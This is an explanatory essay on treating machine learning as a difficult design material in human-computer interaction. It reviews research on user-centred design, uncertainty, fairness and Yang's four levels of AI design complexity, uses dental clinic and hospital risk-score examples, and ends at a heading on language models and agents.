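# AI as a difficult design material: user-centred design for fairness, robustness and uncertainty

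## What is a design material, and how do designers normally work?

In human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, a design material is whatever a designer shapes into a product, such as wood for a table or software for a banking app. A material's properties both limit and suggest what a designer can make from it. Since about 2017, researchers in the field have applied the term to machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many of them describe it as an unusually difficult material. Liao, Pribić and colleagues at IBM went further in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), arguing that AI products need design processes made for particular problems. They worked on how to explain an AI system to its users, and named fairness, robustness,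 errors and uncertainty as other problems that deserve their own processes.

Whether AI really calls for new ways of working depends on what the old ways are.

### An ordinary project, from research to handoff

A user experience (UX) designer designs how people experience and use a product. Liao and colleagues also count researchers who study users as designers. Designers' standard method is user-centred design, a repeated cycle of studying users, defining what they need, making prototypes and testing those with users. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) codified this method in the standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which it reviewed and confirmed in 2025. ISO prefers the term "human-centred" because a product can affect people who never use it, but acknowledges that in practice the two terms often mean the same thing.

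Suppose a dental clinic wants a web page, with no AI in it, where patients can book, move and cancel appointments. The designer starts with research. She spends two days at the reception desk listening to phone calls, and interviews a dozen patients and both receptionists. ISO's definition of users includes people who operate or support a system, so the receptionists belong in the study too. She finds that most callers want to move an existing appointment rather than book a new one, and that they ring at lunchtime because they are at work the rest of the day.

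She then defines the problem by writing a requirement from her notes that a patient with a phone and a short break should be able to move an appointment in under a minute. She sketches six rough versions on paper, quick enough to draw that she can throw them away. One opens on a calendar, and another opens on the patient's existing appointment with a "move" button beside it. The version with the button looks better, so she turns it into a prototype, which ISO defines as a representation of all or part of a system that, although limited in some way, people can use for analysis, design and evaluation. Both a sketch and a nearly complete program fit this definition. Hers is a set of linked pictures, so tapping the button brings up the next picture without booking anything.

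Six patients try it. Four move the appointment successfully but say they would still phone the clinic, because they saw no sign that the old slot had been cancelled. She adds a confirmation and tests again. This time a father asks how to move his two children's appointments together, which she had not considered, so she goes back to the requirements. ISO's reason for working in cycles is that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the beginning, and many needs emerge only once users have a possible solution in front of them.

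When the last round of prototype tests goes well, the designer sends the engineers the final screens, with measurements and notes on what each button does, and they write the code. This is the handoff, where one profession passes finished work to the next with little joint work before or after. ISO's standard has a clause on communicating the design to the people who will implement it, but all of its activities can apply at any stage of development, and it calls for user feedback once the product is in operation. A designer who moves on to another project after the handoff is following custom more than the standard.

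Designers often draw this process as two diamonds side by side. The shape comes from the Design Council, a British organisation. In 2003 its design director, Richard Eisermann, asked his team how they would describe the design process and found that they had no standard answer. In Design Council's *The Double Diamond*, he says the team codified existing practice, renamed the steps and popularised the result. Each diamond widens and then narrows. In Design Council's *Framework for Innovation*, "discover" widens the view of the problem and "define" narrows it to a clear statement. "Develop" then opens up many possible answers, and "deliver" tests them on a small scale, rejecting some and improving others. At the clinic, listening to phone calls was the "discover" stage, and the one-minute requirement completed the "define" stage. The Design Council insists that the process is not linear, as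 the example of the father with two children shows.

For *How Experienced Designers of Enterprise Applications Engage AI as a Design Material*, Yildirim, Kass and colleagues (2022) ran workshops with designers who build AI software for businesses. They found that these designers also followed the four phases of the double diamond, with shorter engineering cycles inside each phase.

The handoff between designers and developers causes trouble even where no AI is involved. Feng, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Collaborative Practices and Tools of Professional UX Practitioners in Software Organizations*, surveyed 114 practitioners at organisations in the United States. Most worked mainly in a single shared design tool, such as Figma, in which colleagues can view and edit the same drawing at once. Even with these tools, designers and developers lacked each other's knowledge, and the finished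 software still differed from the design. The tools also created a new problem because developers had to sort through design details that were irrelevant to them.

*Data Changes Everything* (2019), a study of handoffs in data visualisation, cites a list of typical breakdowns from earlier research: designers leave out critical details, ignore edge cases, or disregard technical limits. At the clinic, an edge case might be a week with no free slots. If the designer never drew that screen, a developer will have to invent one. *Who is to Blame* (2025), a review of research on designers and developers, found that designers complained of strained communication and too little contact during the handoff, while developers misread designs or had to recreate the documentation. These findings concern software in general, so friction between the two professions is not by itself evidence that AI is a special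 material.

### Conversation with a material

The idea that a designer converses with materials comes from Donald Schön, who taught at MIT and spent years watching professionals work, including architects, psychiatrists and jazz musicians. In a 1983 chapter, *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, he described designing as "a conversation with the materials of a situation". In a later talk (Schön, 1992), he explained that the designer sees, makes a move, and sees again. He called the situation's response to a move "back-talk".

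The phrase is a metaphor, which Schön explained with cases in an interview about software design, Schön and Bennett's *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996). In one, an architecture student sketches a building onto a sloping site. Once the lines are on paper, she sees that the contours of the ground do not fit the shape of the building, which she had not expected. She decides that the site needs a geometry imposed on it, draws one over the contours, and looks again. Schön called this reflection in action, meaning that a surprise makes the designer think about what she is doing while she is still doing it, in time to change what she does next.

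Surprise is central because, according to Schön, every move has consequences that the designer did not intend. His example was Gillette, whose developers in the 1950s made razor blades sharper by honing them twice. The second honing also increased the blade's surface area, which made it corrode more easily, so they looked for a coating and found that silicone worked.

A second example from the interview shows that a good conversation depends on feedback that is quick, clear and sometimes surprising. Students at MIT used a program called Growltiger to draw a bridge, choose its materials and dimensions, and put a load on it. After each change, they saw at once how far the bridge bent. The developers regarded Growltiger as a design tool and denied that it was for teaching, but the students learned a great deal from it. A student might find that a structure became stiffer as she took material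 away, puzzle over that, and only then understand equations she had already seen.

Wood behaves in much the same way for a carpenter. If she planes a board against the grain and the surface tears, she turns the board around. If she finds a knot where she meant to cut a joint, she moves the joint. Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar (2021), in *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences*, mention hardness, grain, knots and weak points as the feedback that leads a woodworker to revise a design. Dew and Rosner, in *Lessons from Woodshop*, followed a timber-framing programme for tiny houses over eighteen months to see what interaction designers could learn from a material that is living and finite, and that people have to maintain after building with it.

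While Schön was concerned with what happens at the drawing board, the historian Dennis Doordan considered the whole life of a material. His 2003 essay *On Materials* divides it into three stages. *Fabrication* is the extraction, refining and preparation of the material. *Application* turns it into products. *Appreciation* is how the people who come into contact with it receive it. Doordan worked mainly on aluminium, but he noted that the scheme suits natural materials just as well if "cultivation" replaces "fabrication". With oak, for example, a forester grows the tree, a sawmill cuts and dries the wood, and a furniture maker builds a table. A family then decides that the table looks solid and respectable, or old-fashioned, and may well change its mind over the years. Doordan warned against separating the stages too sharply, because designers respond to what buyers think, and the people who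 make a material take advice from those who use it.

How much people like a material can depend on what they believe about it as well as on how it performs. In *On Materials Experience*, Karana, Pedgley and Rognoli (2015) describe an acoustic guitar made largely of foamed plastic and plywood. People tend to be wary of plastic instruments, but in blind tests, listeners could not tell this one from an expensive wooden guitar.

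Researchers differ on how much of a material is settled before design begins. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that researchers in human-computer interaction usually treat a material as a *given*, something with fixed properties that the designer explores and then exploits. Wood is one example. Another is a radio tag used to track parcels, whose signal strength and storage capacity exist before anyone thinks of a product for it. Doordan, however, held that materials are part of the design problem. He quoted the architect Mies van der Rohe, who saw a danger in aluminium because "you can do with it what you like". The two views can be reconciled, because designers still have to decide how to use a material whose properties are fixed. A furniture maker cannot change how an oak has grown, but she has to decide whether oak is right for the table and which boards to use where.

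The clinic's booking page is made of software, and the designer's conversation with that material is less direct because she probably doesn't write the code. Yang, Scuito and colleagues (2018) note in *Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning* that designers often need developers to stand in for the material when they want to know what software can do. Still, her linked pictures gave her plenty of back-talk with very little effort, because a button in the finished page will do what the button in the prototype appeared to do, every time and for every patient.

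### Some machine-learning vocabulary

As summarised in *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines AI as a machine that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content. The part of the system that works this out is the *model*, which can be thought of as a very large formula with adjustable numbers. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula gives roughly the right outputs for a collection of examples, called the *training data*. The model's output for a new input is called a *prediction*, even if it has nothing to do with the future.

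Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, taught this to 27 UX practitioners in about ten minutes, using a free Google tool that requires no programming. The participants trained a model to tell two breeds of dog apart by giving the tool twenty photographs of each, without writing any rules about ears or fur. To add a third breed, they added twenty photographs of it and retrained the model. They then tried the model on photographs that were not in the training data, including one the researchers had picked because the model would get it wrong. Some, but not all, of the participants noticed the mistake.

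A *language model* is a model trained on a huge amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. By doing this repeatedly, it can produce an answer to a question, a summary or a computer program. Chat assistants are built on such models. A *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model to work from, such as a user's question or standing instructions that a product team has written in advance. Changing the prompt can change the model's behaviour without any new training. An *agent* is a system in which a language model selects actions as well as words. It might open a web page, use the contents to select its next step, and continue until the task is finished. For example, a patient of the dental clinic could ask an agent to move Tuesday's appointment, and the agent would go through the booking page for them.

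### AI as material and AI as tool

AI can be a designer's *tool* or part of the *material* she designs with, and the two are easy to confuse. If the clinic's designer asks a chat assistant to suggest wording for the confirmation message, AI is her tool, and the booking page remains a product without AI. If the page itself predicted which patients were likely to miss their appointments, AI would be part of the material, even if she used no AI to design the page.

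Designers already commonly use AI as a tool. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami surveyed 443 designers between August 2025 and February 2026, and 79.7% had used AI in at least one phase of the double diamond. Use was heaviest early on, with 318 using it in the discover phase and 182 in deliver. The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and 47% of the sample was in Iran, so the exact share is weak evidence about designers in general. It also doesn't measure how hard AI is to build into a product, which is the difficulty meant by calling AI a difficult design material.

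The two capacities can overlap. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) had 18 designers use generative AI to think up new AI products, so they were designing with AI and for AI at once. The researchers worry that assumptions in the tool, such as a preference for efficiency, may slip into the product without the designer noticing. They also think generative models give a new kind of back-talk, because a model returns its own interpretation of what the designer wanted, whereas wood resists physically. One short session with each of 18 people can show that designers think about such risks, but it can hardly show how often the assumptions carry over.

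A hospital risk-prediction system is a clearer case of AI as a design material. Liao and colleagues describe the system, which a team at a technology company was working on with a large hospital in 2020. It uses a patient's profile, including medical history and social and demographic information, to predict the risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay for an urgent condition. It was trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mostly covers older people. The intended users are healthcare providers, who could use the predictions to identify high-risk patients and manage their care accordingly. Patients do not operate the system themselves, but a wrong prediction could affect their care.

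## How does machine learning differ from the materials designers knew before?

The dental clinic's designer knew her material well enough to imitate it with linked pictures, but in 2017 many designers could not do that with machine learning. Two publications from that year address this problem. One is a survey of practitioners about their own work, and the other is an essay that starts from the technology and considers what it will require of designers.

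### What practitioners reported in 2017

For *UX Design Innovation* (2017), Dove, Halskov, Forlizzi and Zimmerman asked UX practitioners whether their design education had included machine learning, how they worked with developers to create new things, and what challenges they had met. *Flatpack ML* (Winter and Jackson, 2020) reports that 51 people took part and that most had already worked with machine-learning experts, but still had trouble grasping the material because a person and a model approach the same thing so differently. They lacked prototyping tools for experiencing machine learning in realistic situations, and they often misjudged what it could do. *Making Machine Learning Tangible for UX Designers* (Fass and Groves, 2019) adds that the respondents found the technology complex and obscure, and worried about its ethics and cost.

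These answers show that designers were struggling, but not whether they struggled because machine learning is a strange material or only because it was new to them. Print designers who moved to the web in the 1990s might have given similar answers, and most of their difficulties went away with training and better tools.

Designers also complain that they join AI projects late, when others have already decided what the product does, and that all they can do is put "lipstick on the pig". The survey suggests that they don't always join so late. A blog post, *UX Design Teams and AI*, gives its figures for 27 design teams. Eight teams gave an interactive form to an idea that came from engineers, data scientists or others. The other 19 (70%) thought of the idea themselves or developed it jointly with colleagues from other professions. These figures are second-hand and rely on practitioners' reports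 about their own projects, and people may well overstate their part in a good idea.

One remedy for the intangibility of machine learning is to represent it with physical materials. Fass and Groves ran a day-long workshop with twelve designers at a London agency, none of whom had worked directly with machine learning. One group stacked coloured transparent discs that could go in any order, to represent the many versions of a person that a system might assemble from their data. Two participants made a cape from a sheet and bubble wrap and taped magazines and toy fruit to it, to represent accumulating personal data. These objects prompted discussion of identity, privacy and the illusion of accuracy that such systems project. But acetate and tape can't reproduce what a system does, such as mistaking one person for another, so the designers learned more about how they felt about machine learning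 than about how it behaves.

### Six challenges and a coffee brewer

In *Intelligence on Tap*, Holmquist (2017) expected AI to become a service that designers could plug into any product, much as they build web pages without understanding network protocols. He thought working with it could be as radical a change as the move from paper to screen, and listed six challenges, some of which conflict with each other.

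Holmquist called the first *transparency*. Users need to know that a system bases its decisions on incoming information instead of fixed rules. They should be able to see what it decided and why, and to undo the decision. He suggested that a device might need an "it depends" button as well as on and off, which would leave the choice to the device.

*Opacity* makes this harder. Even the people who train a neural network, a model built from many simple connected units, can't explain exactly how it reaches a result. Google's engineers found that a translation network had developed its own intermediate format. After training on Japanese to English and English to Korean, such a network could in principle translate Japanese to Korean, although nobody had designed it to. The designer therefore has to be open with users about a process that no one can fully describe, which Holmquist acknowledged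 is somewhat contradictory.

Unpredictability can be a benefit. Google DeepMind's Go program won while making moves that no human player would have made. A designer who suppressed every surprising output would also lose the good ones.

The remaining challenges concern what happens after release. Holmquist used *learning* to mean that a system should keep improving from use without turning its users into trainers. *Evolution* is the effect of that improvement on people who are used to the old version. In his example, a woman sets her coffee brewer for a certain time but always gets up late, so her coffee is a little cold, which she doesn't mind. The brewer records her habits and one morning starts ten minutes later, so she scalds her mouth on coffee that is hotter than she expects.

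The brewer has improved by any technical measure, but its owner had adapted to the flaw. Holmquist wanted learning to be completely unobtrusive, yet here unobtrusive learning burns her. He proposed telling users about such changes, and his last challenge, *shared control*, extends this idea. The interface should show how control is divided at any moment, including how far the system may act alone and how much it may change itself. For example, the brewer might propose a later start and wait for her approval.

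The same thing could happen with the hospital's risk-prediction system, with more serious consequences. Suppose nurses notice that it overrates patients with a certain long-standing condition, and learn to discount those scores. Engineers then retrain the model and fix the fault. Until someone tells the nurses, they will keep discounting scores that are now correct. Wood changes after delivery too, but it doesn't adapt to people's habits, and a carpenter knows to leave room for a table top to swell in damp weather.

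Holmquist also warned that designers who worked with AI without firmly understanding its limits would almost certainly fail. He considered the most important limit to be that neural networks could not understand a basic sentence. They were far from capable of intelligent conversation, and Facebook's chatbots had correctly fulfilled only about 30% of requests. He therefore advised designers to use AI to sift large amounts of data, not to replace conversations between people.

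That limit no longer holds. Chat assistants can now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and the designers whom Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues studied in 2026 could develop a product idea by discussing it with one. Adapting a ready-made network also took a lot of expert help in 2017, but a product team can now change what a language model does by rewriting its prompt. This is close to the intelligence on tap that Holmquist predicted. His warning that poor data leads to poor decisions still applies, and none of the six challenges depended on software being bad at conversation.

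The fate of Holmquist's list of limits suggests that AI also differs from older materials in how quickly knowledge of it goes out of date. What a furniture maker learned about oak in 2017 is still true, but a designer who learned Holmquist's limits that year and never checked them again would now be turning down products that work.

### Properties that arrive with the product

Subramonyam and colleagues argued in 2021 that a machine learning model's properties emerge only as people design the application, whereas a radio tag's properties exist before the product does.

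Subramonyam and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, using the example of a to-do list that creates tasks automatically from a person's email. To build the model, engineers need the designer's knowledge of who the users are, how they think about tasks, and what their emails mean to them. But the designer can't work out how the list should behave until she knows what the model can find.

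When a manager emails her assistant, "It would be nice to see those figures at some point," the message is a task for the assistant but not for a colleague who was only copied in. Someone has to decide such cases and label the training examples accordingly. The model will then reproduce those decisions, so a judgement about users becomes part of the material designers work with.

Designing the same to-do list for mixed reality, where a headset places computer graphics in the room around the wearer, would be easier. The designer can put on the headset and find out how wide its field of view is and which hand gestures it registers. She can then move things around and change their colours. The headset had these properties before she started on the to-do list, and they will be the same for the next product.

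Subramonyam and colleagues give three reasons why AI is deficient as a ready-made material. First, engineers describe it in abstractions such as "supervised learning" (training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer), which a designer can't simply try out on a to-do list. Second, once the engineers have built a model, she can't readily alter it as she would a colour or a shape. Third, many systems keep changing through feedback, so she has to anticipate what the material will become, as with the coffee brewer.

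In the hospital system, the team has to define "risk" by choosing which events count as adverse and how far ahead to look. A provider with time to call ten patients a week may need a different ranking from one who can call two hundred. No single figure describes the model's accuracy either, because it was trained mainly on Medicare claims and may do worse for a patient of thirty than for one of eighty.

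General-purpose language models considerably weaken the first two reasons in this argument. A designer can paste twenty emails into a chat assistant, see which tasks it lists, and reword her instructions until the list improves. Like the radio tag, the model existed before her product did. But she still has to decide what counts as a task, and success with her own emails is weak evidence that the model will work on anyone else's.

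Materials were made to suit products before AI, as Gillette's search for a razor blade coating shows. But a chemist can measure how well silicone resists corrosion without knowing who will use the blade, whereas measuring how well a model finds tasks in emails requires a collection of emails and somebody's opinion about which ones contain tasks. The claim that AI's properties emerge with the application therefore seems strongest as a claim about what people must define before they can measure those properties. Subramonyam and colleagues concluded that designers and engineers should create the material and the product together, and tried this with ten pairs.

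### Designing with uncertainty

If a model's behaviour is partly unknown until people use it, designers can try to reduce the uncertainty or explain it. In *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021) want designers to also use it. They regard uncertainty as a basic property of anything machine learning produces, and complain that designers have treated it as an obstacle.

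Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in machine learning. *Data uncertainty* comes from noise in the training examples or in the input. In pictures, it tends to occur at the edges of objects. *Model uncertainty* concerns how well the model fits the world, since any model is only one way of describing the patterns in its data and may meet conditions unlike those in its training. One system for labelling street scenes mislabelled footpaths as road because of model uncertainty. In the hospital system, a diagnosis missing from a claim would add data uncertainty, while a young patient would raise model uncertainty. Engineers can compute both kinds, so a designer can work with uncertainty as a quantity that differs from case to case.

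Benjamin and colleagues then reinterpreted four design projects using post-phenomenology, a branch of the philosophy of technology that studies how devices shape what people perceive and do. A thermometer, for instance, lets people read heat as a number. From the four projects they drew three concepts, which they describe as provocative.

The most general difference is *thingly uncertainty*. An object that uses machine learning can only estimate what is around it, so its relation to its surroundings varies. A thermostat responds to 18 degrees the same way every time, but a camera that recognises people may register a visitor one evening and miss her the next.

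Benjamin and colleagues describe *pattern leakage*, in which a model alters the world it is meant to represent. With a smart home camera, people usually worry about data leaking into the system, such as footage of a neighbour's guest, but pattern leakage runs in the other direction. A model trained to recognise people can't tell the owner's porch from the neighbour's, and it may mistake a portrait on the side of a delivery van for a person. The household may then act on an alert about a visitor who doesn't exist. If the system goes on to learn from its own detections, the mistake can become entrenched.

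They found the same effect in a design fiction about workers who moderate harmful images while a device reads their brainwaves. The recognition model was trained on laboratory stimuli, so it could easily misclassify other brain activity as the target signal. The workers doubt the readings, but they hold their eyelids open to get through as many images as possible.

*Futures creep* is the way predictions change how people experience the present. One of the four projects was a set of household bowls that exchanged messages in Morse code. Each bowl adjusted its waking times based on when it had reached the others, so the beeping in the kitchen depended on the bowls' predictions rather than on anything the household did. One participant kept trying to grab the bowls while they were sending messages, hoping to learn to tell them apart.

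Both effects could occur in the hospital. Staff may treat a patient with a high score differently because of an emergency that may never happen. If a nurse's phone call prevents the emergency, the records will show a high-risk patient who had no emergency, and a model retrained on those records could learn that patients like her are at low risk.

Four projects, chosen for their variety and reinterpreted by philosophically minded researchers, can't show that users benefit from designs that embrace uncertainty. Benjamin and colleagues accept that engineers often have good reason to minimise it. A camera that exaggerates its own mistakes might be an interesting object in a living room, but hospital staff would not want one on a ward. The concepts seem more useful for noticing side effects than as a guide to designing products. Showing clinicians that a score is uncertain is a separate problem.

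### What the word "material" can hide

*Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating AI as a design material has benefits but downplays how a model is made, including collecting and selecting data, training, and applying the result. Designers may then accept a finished model as given, as a carpenter accepts the properties of oak. UX designers often receive a model that others have already developed, and can explore only what it can do and what outputs it might give.

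The evidence comes from nine artworks whose makers had published accounts of how they used machine learning. For *POSTcard Landscapes from Lanzarote*, the artists Varvara & Mar gathered public photographs of the island and divided them into a tourist's view and a local view. They trained one image-generating model on each set and made a video from each. Their main design decision was the choice of photographs, which they made before training either model. For *Learning to See*, Memo Akten worked with models after they had been trained. He applied models trained on pictures of waves, flowers and fire to live video of phone chargers, pens and cloth, so that these objects appeared as waves, flowers and fire.

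Sivertsen and colleagues argue that product teams face decisions of the same kind. Someone decides which data to leave out, how much error is acceptable for these users, and whether the model's categories suit the setting. Engineers tend to treat these decisions as technical details, although they directly affect users. One example in the hospital is the use of insurance claims as training data. Claims record billed care, so a patient who rarely saw a doctor may look healthier in the data than she is.

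Nine artworks, known largely through their makers' accounts, show that design *can* happen within the process, but not that a UX designer in a company would get access to it or know what to do there. Artists also have a freedom that hospitals lack, since a strange output may be exactly what an artist wants.

The objection applies only if the metaphor implies that the material arrives finished. Doordan's three stages already include fabrication, so a designer can call a model a material and still ask how it was made. In *ML Lifecycle Canvas*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues blame designers' difficulties on machine learning's "ever-changing and growable nature", and propose a design method that likewise treats it as a material, with its own lifecycle.

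Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues point out that skilled makers follow and respond to their materials, so a two-way exchange doesn't set AI apart. This answers another criticism, that AI differs from materials because they are passive. The difference is the model's own interpretation, which can influence the design.

Recent work on *material agency* studies this influence in practice. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns, 2026) uses the term to describe how a model's possibilities, tendencies and constraints help to shape what people make, without implying that the model has intentions. This influence becomes visible only as people work with the model. On this view, a designer can learn to use characteristic behaviour that an engineer might want to remove.

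Zheng and colleagues' example is Latent Terrain, a toolkit for building musical instruments. It uses models that compress a sound into a short series of numbers and rebuild a sound from such a series. Each series is a point in what is called a latent space, whose directions don't correspond neatly to musical qualities a player would recognise. The toolkit connects points on a flat surface to points in this space. In one instrument, a musician moves a stylus across a tablet and hears the result at once.

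The toolkit also partly addresses the objection about hidden processes, because users can supply their own recordings, train their own mapping and choose between several sound models. Four artists contributed projects, including a virtual gallery about the sounds of old courtyard neighbourhoods in Beijing. Jiatong Liu, who made the gallery, found that these models change a sound's whole structure and order, whereas conventional effects such as reverb modify the sound. All four artists were already interested in this kind of sound synthesis, and the researchers describing their work had also built the tools. The case is therefore better evidence that such a practice is possible than that most designers could take it up.

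Schön's conversation with a material also depends on speed. The musician comes very close to it because she hears what a movement does while her hand is still moving. A hospital team that changes its training data may wait months to learn which patients had an emergency. It can test the new model on old records the same afternoon, but those records can't show what a nurse will do when she sees the score.

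## Is AI uniquely difficult to design with?

AI is harder to design with because it gives slow feedback and is hard to imitate. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) accept that AI systems also make unpredictable errors, which spoil the user's experience and sometimes harm society. But they start from the objection that people in human-computer interaction routinely work with complex technology and try to limit its unintended consequences, so it isn't obvious why AI should need separate treatment.

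### Two sources of difficulty

The survey by Dove and colleagues had found that designers misjudged AI's abilities and lacked prototyping tools. Other research had found that some designers struggled to think of new uses for AI, or could not test a design properly without releasing the system. Others could not find an AI engineer to work with, or shared no common language with the one they found. Proposed remedies ranged from teaching designers more about the technology to creating AI-specific design processes. Yang and colleagues wanted to know which of these difficulties are specific to AI and which come with any ambitious software project.

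To answer that, they needed a definition of AI, which even AI researchers dispute and keep revising. Their working definition covers computer systems that interpret external data, learn from it, and use what they learn to achieve particular goals by adapting flexibly. The dental clinic's booking page doesn't meet this definition, however complicated its code, but it would if it learned to predict missed appointments.

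Within that boundary, Yang and colleagues collected cases of people sketching and prototyping AI products. The cases came from their work designing AI applications, studying UX practitioners, and teaching a workshop and a course. They concentrated on sketching and prototyping because they thought the reasons these go wrong might also explain the other difficulties. They then looked for attributes of AI systems that could explain where designers got stuck. The researchers were interpreting cases they knew well, and they did not compare them with equally complex projects that used no AI. Their analysis can therefore give good reasons for blaming AI for a difficulty, but it can't measure how much of the difficulty AI causes.

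They found two attributes. The first is *capability uncertainty*: people don't know what a system will be able to do or how well it will do it. This uncertainty is greatest at the start of a project, when designers are looking for ideas. Studying existing products helps only partly, because AI could do more than they do. The team learns more once it has a working system, but by then the designer has already had to choose an idea. Even then, the team can't be sure how well the system will serve a particular user in a particular situation.

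The second attribute is *output complexity*, which depends on how many different outputs a system can produce and how hard they are to summarise in a sketch. Yang and colleagues give driving directions and Apple's voice assistant Siri as examples.

The number of possible outputs can't fully explain why AI is difficult to design with. A bank's app can display billions of different balances, but its designer needs to draw only one, because the others fit the same space and users read them the same way. Siri's answers differ in ways that affect the design. One might be tomorrow's weather and another a phone call to the wrong Anna, and a designer who sketches the first learns almost nothing about how to handle the second.

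### From a face detector to a newsfeed

Yang and colleagues use these attributes to sort AI systems into four levels. A level 1 system, which they call *probabilistic*, learns from a single self-contained dataset and produces a small, fixed set of outputs. A face detector, for example, reports whether a photograph contains a face. The designer of a camera app has four situations to design for: the detector finds a face that is there, misses one, reports one that isn't there, or correctly reports none. Yang and colleagues see no particular challenge at this level in understanding what the system can do, imagining uses for it, prototyping and testing it, or working with engineers.

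All four activities become hard at level 4, which consists of *evolving, adaptive* systems that keep learning from new data after release and have open-ended outputs. One example is a newsfeed ranker, which decides which posts each person sees and in what order. If it picks and orders ten posts out of fifty, there are 50 × 49 × … × 41 possible feeds, or about 37 quadrillion. A designer can sketch a feed with invented posts, but the sketch won't show whether a real feed is good, because that depends on which posts it contains and who is reading them. People's clicks also change what the ranker shows next, so designers can learn little from a test in the first week about how the feed will work in the third month.

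Working with engineers is harder too, because designers and engineers have to work together to predict how the ranker's performance will change with use, reduce its biases, and tell from users' behaviour when it has made a mistake. Someone may scroll past a post because it was a poor recommendation or because they ran out of time to read it.

Yang and colleagues used these two extremes to illustrate the framework. *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (Yang, 2020), the dissertation behind the framework, summarises levels 2 and 3 as intermediate. The two sources of difficulty suggest what belongs there. A route planner that learned from one year of traffic data and then stopped learning has complicated outputs but stable abilities. It is hard to sketch because a motorway journey and a maze of one-way streets need different on-screen help. A spam filter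 that learns whenever someone marks a message as junk has simple outputs, but its abilities keep changing. Its designer can draw every screen in a morning but can't yet test how the filter will behave after six months of use.

Placing the route planner at level 2 and the spam filter at level 3 fits two other points made by Yang and colleagues. They found that simulators built from hand-written rules work for prototyping systems at levels 1 and 2, but not at levels 3 and 4. They also recommended treating systems at levels 3 and 4 as living combinations of people and technology, which makes most sense if systems at both levels learn after release.

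The hospital's risk score would start at level 1, because the model learned from a fixed set of insurance claims and produces one score per patient. If engineers regularly retrain it on records that nurses' phone calls have altered, the system behaves more like the spam filter, even though its interface stays the same.

### Simple systems with unequal errors

Face detection is one of the framework's simplest cases, yet software that analyses faces has been much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) lists faulty facial recognition and biased automatic photo cropping among the known failures of AI products. Cropping tools can be biased even though their output is just a rectangle, which is very easy to sketch.

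These failures don't refute the claim about sketching, because how hard a system is to sketch is separate from how much harm it can do. A program that writes limericks for birthday cards, for example, has endless possible outputs but will rarely hurt anyone. Yang claims that current design methods are most effective for level 1 systems. She can't have meant that these systems are harmless, since her own level 1 example in the dissertation supports doctors in life-and-death treatment decisions.

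The claim about testing is harder to defend. Suppose a face detector misses one face in a hundred in one group of people and one in ten in another. Six people try it, as six patients tried the clinic's booking page. Five are from the first group and one is from the second, and each takes a single photograph. The chance that the detector gets all six right is 0.99⁵ × 0.9, or about 86%. The team would therefore find nothing wrong in about six rounds of testing out of seven. In the seventh, they would see one missed face and might well attribute it to something else, such as the lighting.

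Six testers were enough at the clinic because the confirmation was missing for everybody. To find unequal errors, a team needs hundreds of photographs from each group, and somebody has to think of dividing them into groups. This differs from ordinary user testing, though the difference is easy to explain. It also means that capability uncertainty exists at level 1, because the definition includes how well a system performs, and an average can hide that it performs well for some people and badly for others.

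The four levels are much better for predicting when paper sketches will stop being informative than for deciding where to look for unfairness. Yang and colleagues list reducing bias as a challenge at level 4 and no particular challenges at level 1, so a team that used the levels to look for unfairness would wrongly overlook level 1 systems.

### Different in kind, or in degree?

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a tutorial from 2020, calls AI systems "fundamentally different from traditional computing systems" because they are probabilistic and inherently uncertain. Xu (2021) likewise identified seven issues that professionals in human-computer interaction had not met in systems without AI. But Xu also thinks that AI developers are repeating a mistake from the 1980s, when developers of the first personal computers put the technology first and ignored ordinary users. The resulting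 problems helped to create the field of human-computer interaction.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, Bondre argues that AI differs from other complex new technologies mostly in degree. They all involve unclear user needs, friction between professions and results that are hard to evaluate, and AI makes these problems worse. Bondre therefore wants to adapt existing design methods instead of replacing them. One such method is value sensitive design, in which a team asks whose values a technology affects and where those values conflict. Researchers developed it for large, complex systems before the current wave of AI, and Bondre would extend it from the planning stage to the whole life of a product.

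Bondre uses chatbots as an example. Designers spent years learning to script conversations, with a prepared reply for each thing a user might say. Language models then made fixed scripts unsuitable, and researchers turned to writing prompts. Techniques for particular dialogues went out of date, but what designers had learned about how people want to talk to a machine remained useful. Bondre does make an exception for some difficulties. AI systems act with some autonomy, are opaque even to their makers, and produce outputs that designers can't reliably predict. This exception is considerable because unpredictable output is a large part of what Yang and colleagues were trying to explain.

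Some experienced designers are more relaxed than either camp, and have described machine learning as "just like JavaScript", a common programming language for web pages.

Both of Yang's attributes can also be found in systems without AI. The designer of an online forum can't sketch what people will post, and the forum's character changes as members come and go. Yang and colleagues mention a similar precedent in research on how to prototype workplace knowledge-sharing systems, whose use changes along with their users and organisation. Yang (2021), in *SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award*, compares the change in outlook that AI requires to the earlier move from desktop computers to computing spread throughout people's surroundings. If that comparison holds, designers have been through a similar change before.

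"Uniquely" therefore seems too strong, but an important difference remains. In a forum, people write the surprising posts, and most readers know that. When a newsfeed ranker or a chat assistant produces something surprising, it comes from the product itself, and the team has to answer for output that none of them wrote or saw. An ordinary program can also surprise its makers, but they can usually find the faulty line and correct it.

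### Language models and agents

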